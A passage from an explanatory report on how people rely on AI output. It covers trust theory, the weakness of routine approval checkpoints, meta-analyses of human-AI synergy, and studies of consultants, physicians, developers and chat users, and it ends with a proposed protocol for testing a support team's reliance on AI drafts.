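People in these experiments often felt that things were under control when they weren't. In *Trust as Extended Control*, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) theorize that this feeling is central to trust. They start from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what the body will sense. When people move an arm and feel what they predicted, they sense that they caused the movement. If someone else lifts the arm, they feel the movement without having predicted it, so they don't feel in control of it.

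Schoeller and colleagues extend this from the body to tools and partners. A practised driver thinks about driving to Liverpool, not about operating the car, because the car responds as expected. On this view, trust is a person's confidence that they can predict how a partner will respond to their actions. A person who trusts an agent can plan many steps ahead with it, while someone who can't predict the agent can plan only a short way ahead, finds the work stressful, and tends to go back to doing it alone. The theory also suggests that boredom could be a sign of over-reliance and surprise a sign of under-reliance.

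Earlier experiments support the link between accurate predictions and feeling in control of one's own movements. Extending that link to trust in a machine is still a proposal. Schoeller and colleagues report no experiment of their own and call their formulation "somewhat hypothetical". They suggest estimating from people's behaviour how confident they are in their predictions about a partner, then testing whether this confidence matches established measures of trust. In the planning experiment, being able to edit plans and steps did not clearly change people's trust. This result is only loosely relevant, because editing may not have made the agent more predictable.

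If the theory is right, users can grow comfortable with an agent because it is predictable, even when its results are wrong. For example, an agent that always fills in missing prices with a guess is predictable but might never produce a correct total.

### Why approval isn't the same as control

A simple calculation shows how little a right to approve may achieve. Suppose the agent gets each of the five steps after the plan right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and one error spoils the quiz. If *e* is the error rate per step and *r* is the share of errors that the user catches and fixes, then

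*chance that all five steps succeed = (1 − e × (1 − r))⁵*

| User's review | Errors caught and fixed | All five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77% |
| Routine approval of every step | 10% | 79% |
| Careful review of every step | 70% | 93% |

The routine reviewer and the careful reviewer have the same formal power, since both see every step and can stop any of them. But over 100 quizzes, the careful reviewer prevents about 15 failures and the routine one about 2. The log would show five approvals either way, so an employer could hold both equally responsible for an error that only the careful reviewer was likely to catch. The routine reviewer's catch rate of 10% is not far below the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers. At the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues found for silent errors, a quiz would have about an 86% chance of success.

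Reviewers can also spoil good work, as some did with the alarm plan. If a routine reviewer catches 10% of errors but ruins 2% of correct steps, the chance of success falls to 72%, lower than with no review.

To control an agent, users need to know what it is about to do, recognise when it is making a mistake, and be able to correct the mistake before it does harm. A choice between "accept" and "reject" often isn't enough. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, or to return to the faulty step, change it and continue from there.

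### A few checkpoints or many

If constant requests turn review into a routine, users may catch more errors when the AI asks less often. In the five-step example, a user who carefully reviews one step and ignores the other four has an 80% chance of success, slightly better than someone who routinely approves all five. Carefully reviewing two steps raises the chance to 83%.

Placing the checkpoints well helps more. Suppose the agent gets the answer sheet right only 80% of the time and each of the other steps right 99% of the time. Without review, the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time. Carefully reviewing the answer sheet alone raises this to 90%, a gain nearly as large as that from carefully reviewing every step in the first example.

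These figures are based on the assumption that people take more care when an agent asks them less often. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that they do, as does the higher rejection rate for plans than for single commands, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with. None of these researchers tested this directly by randomly assigning people to few or many checkpoints.

Real errors also aren't independent. If the agent picks the wrong date, it will book the wrong evening and invite the teams to it, so checking the date early can prevent errors in several later steps. The quiz-writer can still catch the mistake when the agent requests payment, but only if the request shows the date again and the quiz-writer doesn't assume it is already correct.

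For the quiz, three checkpoints would probably be enough. The quiz-writer could choose the date, compare the answer sheet with sources, and then see the payment and the invitation together before the agent sends either. The agent could do everything else without asking, as long as the quiz-writer can stop it and restore earlier versions. Frequent approvals make more sense when each action could do serious harm and the user can judge it quickly. A team can test a checkpoint by running a drill in which the agent proposes a harmless but clearly wrong action. If hardly any users stop the action, the team should redesign or remove the checkpoint, and not count it as a safeguard in the meantime.

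## Checking the result in real collaborative work

A drill can show whether users stop an obviously wrong action, but not whether a person and an AI produce better work together than either would alone. To find that out, a team needs to score the same tasks done by the human alone, by the AI alone, and by the two together. Comparing the joint score with the human's score shows whether the AI helps the human, and comparing it with the AI's score shows whether the human adds anything to the AI.

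Many tests don't measure how well the AI does alone, which can make a capable model look nearly useless. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose written cases, some with a large language model and some without. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. It therefore seems more likely that the physicians left good advice unused, or got worse advice because they had to write their own prompts, than that the model had little to offer.

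### What 420 papers show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used a meta-analysis to pool the results of many such comparisons from separate experiments. Their October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. An effect size is a measured difference between two groups, such as people with and without AI.

Experiments score work in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues convert every difference to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Leaving out a small correction for small samples, the formula is

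*g = (average score of human with AI − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 would mean that people with AI average 65.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it.

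| Human with AI, compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

On average, then, the experiments found augmentation without synergy. AI improved people's work, but the person and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The same three researchers had found this pattern in 2024 in 370 effect sizes from almost entirely different studies, most of them on older kinds of AI. AI could have improved since then without any progress towards synergy, because a better AI also raises the score that the pair has to beat.

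The synergy figure is less certain than the other because only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the figure shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained clearly negative.

Pairs did better by both standards when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link between explanations and synergy. One possible reason is that explanations make people follow the AI more often, which raises scores when the AI is the stronger of the two.

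These links still need to be tested in future experiments, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments with divided work may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Results varied enormously, and about 93% of the variation reflected differences between the experiments' true effects rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular product. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

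AI agents also did most of the reviewing. They screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its 30 papers. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but almost 10% of all the papers could still contain them.

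### Why a pair can fall short

A lack of synergy doesn't show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little. In the earlier hypothetical example, the AI alone scored 80 out of 100, and a user who made the right choice every time they disagreed with the AI would have scored 90. Two users who relied on the AI in very different ways could both score 75.

| | Cautious user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
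| Accepts the AI's right answers | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Rejects the AI's wrong answers | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Final score | 75 | 75 |

The cautious user loses all 15 points through under-reliance. The trusting user loses 10 through over-reliance and 5 through under-reliance. Both would contribute the same negative result to a meta-analysis, though the cautious user needs encouragement to accept more answers and the trusting user needs help finding errors.

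It helps to know whether the people or the AI did better alone. If people only choose between their own answer and the AI's, they can score below a stronger AI only by rejecting more of its right answers than its wrong ones. In that case, they can also score below what they would have scored alone only by switching to more wrong answers than right ones. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial seem to have rejected too many right answers, while a group of management consultants switched to too many wrong ones.

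### Consultants

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, in the experiment that introduced the idea of a jagged frontier (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts.

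About half the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The other half had to recommend whichever of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet for that task looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed and pretested this task so that GPT-4 would struggle without a lot of human guidance.

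| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand task: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants accepted wrong output on the brand task, which had a right answer. For every 100 consultants given GPT-4 without the lesson, about 14 more made the wrong recommendation than among otherwise similar colleagues who worked alone. GPT-4 produced the error itself, so the result didn't depend on the researchers inventing a convincing mistake. However, the comparison can't show which consultants the AI misled or whether they read its reasoning before they followed it.

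The prompting lesson didn't help consultants avoid mistakes. Those who got it did worse than those who had only GPT-4, although the difference could have been due to chance. Graders who didn't know the right answer found AI-assisted recommendations more coherent than unassisted ones, even when both were wrong. A manager reading a wrong AI-assisted recommendation would therefore have less warning that it was wrong.

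The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the best and worst results could affect their bonuses. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand case because the AI would get it wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often such cases come up in normal work. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Newer models would probably solve this case and fail on others.

### Clinicians

Doctors can accept faulty AI advice even after training in how to use and criticise AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using and criticising AI, and all could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations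 for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who got error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The diagnosis they considered most likely was also right less often in the group with faulty advice (76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%). That group's averages include the three cases where the advice had no errors. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

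Physicians were assigned at random, so the errors clearly lowered the scores, probably because physicians accepted some of them. But the trial had no group without AI. Some physicians would have misdiagnosed a case on their own, and error-free advice may have prevented that mistake in one group but not the other. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't separate the two.

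A later trial used the same method to test a way to reduce the damage. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The gain might have come from rejecting errors, accepting more good advice, or both. A product would need ratings that work on a model's natural mistakes, which other models may share.

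### Programmers

In ordinary work, there is rarely a known correct answer to check a result against. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

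Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time and may not have been due to AI. Pull requests didn't get smaller, so developers weren't just splitting up their work to meet the target.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show whether developers accepted wrong output, because people only reverse errors that someone has noticed. For example, if 2% of changes are faulty and colleagues notice and reverse half of them, the reversal rate is 1%. The rate would still be 1% if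 4% of changes were faulty and colleagues noticed and reversed only a quarter of them.

People at the company did start looking less closely.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a human | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers, and reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. AI-written changes were about as likely as others in the same month to get a human review, and they received slightly more comments. The pressure on reviewers came from the total volume of pull requests and affected all the code.

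*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes that used AI and to 46% on other changes. People in these organisations also reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Fewer comments could mean the code had improved, or automated reviewers had already found the problems. To rule out over-reliance, someone would have to thoroughly examine a random sample of accepted changes.

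### Questioning answers in real conversations

Chat records show what people do when nobody has set them a task. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or donated. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified the replies by whether the user checked the answer ("What is your source?"), challenged it by asserting an error or offering a correction, or carried on without doing either.

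Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the tenth with the highest rates were all above 70%. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more than twice as likely to be in this group as those about writing. This may be partly because a faulty program often fails visibly, unlike a weak paragraph.

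The answers gave users little to check. Chatbots appealed to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers but included a web address in only 1.33%. Biswas and Lin's method for detecting these appeals produced many false alarms, and the records may have lost some links that users saw. Even allowing for the false alarms, the appeals probably outnumbered web addresses by at least ten to one.

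The 28.7% doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because nobody checked which answers were right. A user who carried on may have checked the answer elsewhere, and one who asked "Are you sure?" may have accepted a false reassurance, as some people did in Liu and colleagues' ranking task. The study also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including the last one in a conversation, which is often the one the user uses. Such records would be more informative if experts marked a sample of the answers as right or wrong, then compared how often users questioned each kind.

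### Checking without distrust

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that people can check a system's output as a routine, like proofreading, so checking could increase without trust falling first. In a survey of 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. Respondents' answers about checking had no detectable correlation with their trust in chatbots (0.01). One participant usually trusted the chatbot's response but added, "i always check the response".

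If Pyae is right, a team could build checks into the work without first making users suspicious, just as a pharmacist can verify every prescription without distrusting the doctors who wrote them. Routine checks also don't depend on users sensing when something is wrong, which they do poorly with fluent text.

The survey is weak evidence for this useful idea. It measured trust and checking with one question each, and most participants were students, largely in computing and engineering. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, and the data were compatible with anything from a modest negative link to none. People may also overstate how often they check. Yazan and colleagues' records of web visits provide mixed evidence, since people with more trust checked less, but most had a fixed checking habit.

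### How far laboratory results carry over

*Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent experiments and argues that the field has largely neglected realistic decisions. Many of the experiments use planted errors, online crowdworkers, payments of a few cents and sessions of less than an hour. These features don't all distort the results in the same direction.

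Frequent planted errors can make people warier in an experiment than they would be at work, so the experiment may understate how readily users accept the rare errors of a reliable system. It can still overstate the total harm, because its AI is wrong more often. If an AI is wrong half the time and a user accepts 40% of its errors, the user ends up with 20 errors in 100 answers. With an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, even a user who accepts 80% of the errors ends up with about 2.4.

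In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. They may hurry because they earn more by finishing sooner, or they may know too little about the subject to improve on the AI's answer. But consultants and physicians also accepted AI errors in their own fields.

Low-stakes experiments probably exaggerate over-reliance, since higher stakes reduced errors in the maze and film-quiz experiments. But higher stakes didn't eliminate the problem, and neither did the consultants' bonuses. Real stakes may also reduce over-reliance less than experimental ones when the loss comes months later or falls on somebody else.

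Short sessions could overstate or understate over-reliance, because with longer use people may learn where a system fails, or they may stop checking its work. At the software company, output approached the target only in the tenth month and human review decreased over the same period, changes that an afternoon's experiment would have missed.

The form of the task matters too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of AI in diagnosis use written cases or other structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor has to ask for the facts that a written case provides all at once, and a patient's answer may contradict the AI.

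One trial in real clinics found much less sign of AI influence than the written cases suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they didn't differ clearly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what physicians would have done with a wrong suggestion.

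Laboratory results therefore give good reason to expect that some users will accept errors, but they are not enough to predict how many. A team has to measure that with its own users and tasks.

### A test protocol

Suppose a company's support staff use AI drafts to answer warranty questions, and the company wants to know whether a new interface would improve their work. The AI is wrong on about 1% of the questions.

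The team draws test questions at random from past requests, so that easy and hard ones appear in their usual proportions. Two experts agree on the right answers in advance. The team mixes the questions into the staff's ordinary queue, but the replies go to the researchers instead of to customers. Staff know that the company runs such tests, but not which questions are tests. This keeps the work realistic and ensures that no customer receives a planted error.

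**Comparison groups.** The team randomly splits 75 people into three groups of 25. One group works without AI, one uses the current AI interface, and one uses the new interface. Everyone can still use their usual manuals and consult colleagues. The team also tests the AI alone on the same questions, with the instructions that produce the staff's drafts, and runs each question several times because the output varies. On some questions, staff in the two AI groups give their own answer before they see the AI's draft, so the team can calculate both reliance rates.

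To detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, the team needs roughly 100 errors in each group. At the natural error rate, that would take almost 10,000 answers per group. If each group instead has 25 people who each handle 80 test questions, including four with planted errors, it sees 100 planted errors and about 19 natural ones. The planted errors should copy the kinds of mistake the AI makes, including omissions. The team reports the shares of planted and natural errors caught separately, because a large gap would suggest that the planted errors were unrealistic. It also counts the correct drafts that staff spoiled or discarded.

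At four test questions per working day, the test would last four weeks. The team can then compare the first two weeks with the last two to see whether staff check less over time. Each half would contain only 50 planted errors per group, so the comparison would reveal only a large change. Experts also examine a random sample of the staff's live replies, because complaints alone would miss the errors that customers, like programmers, don't notice.

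The three-way comparison then suggests what to do with each type of question.

| Result | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| Staff with AI beat both staff alone and the AI alone | Keep the two working together, and choose the interface with the less harmful mix of errors |
| Staff with AI beat staff alone but not the AI | Find out which good drafts staff reject, or let the AI answer and have staff check a sample |
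| Staff with AI do worse than staff alone | Withdraw the AI from this type of question until staff can detect its errors |

**Stopping rule.** Before the test starts, the team writes down that it will end after four weeks. If the team checked the results every week and stopped at the first statistically significant difference, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 13%. To allow early stopping, it can require *p* below 0.0125 at each of the four weekly checks, which keeps the overall chance at 5% or less. If a live reply in either AI group tells a customer that a dangerous appliance is safe to use, the team suspends the AI for that type of question and investigates, without waiting for a statistically significant result. It also ends the comparison if the supplier replaces the model, because the results from before and after the change would come from two different systems.
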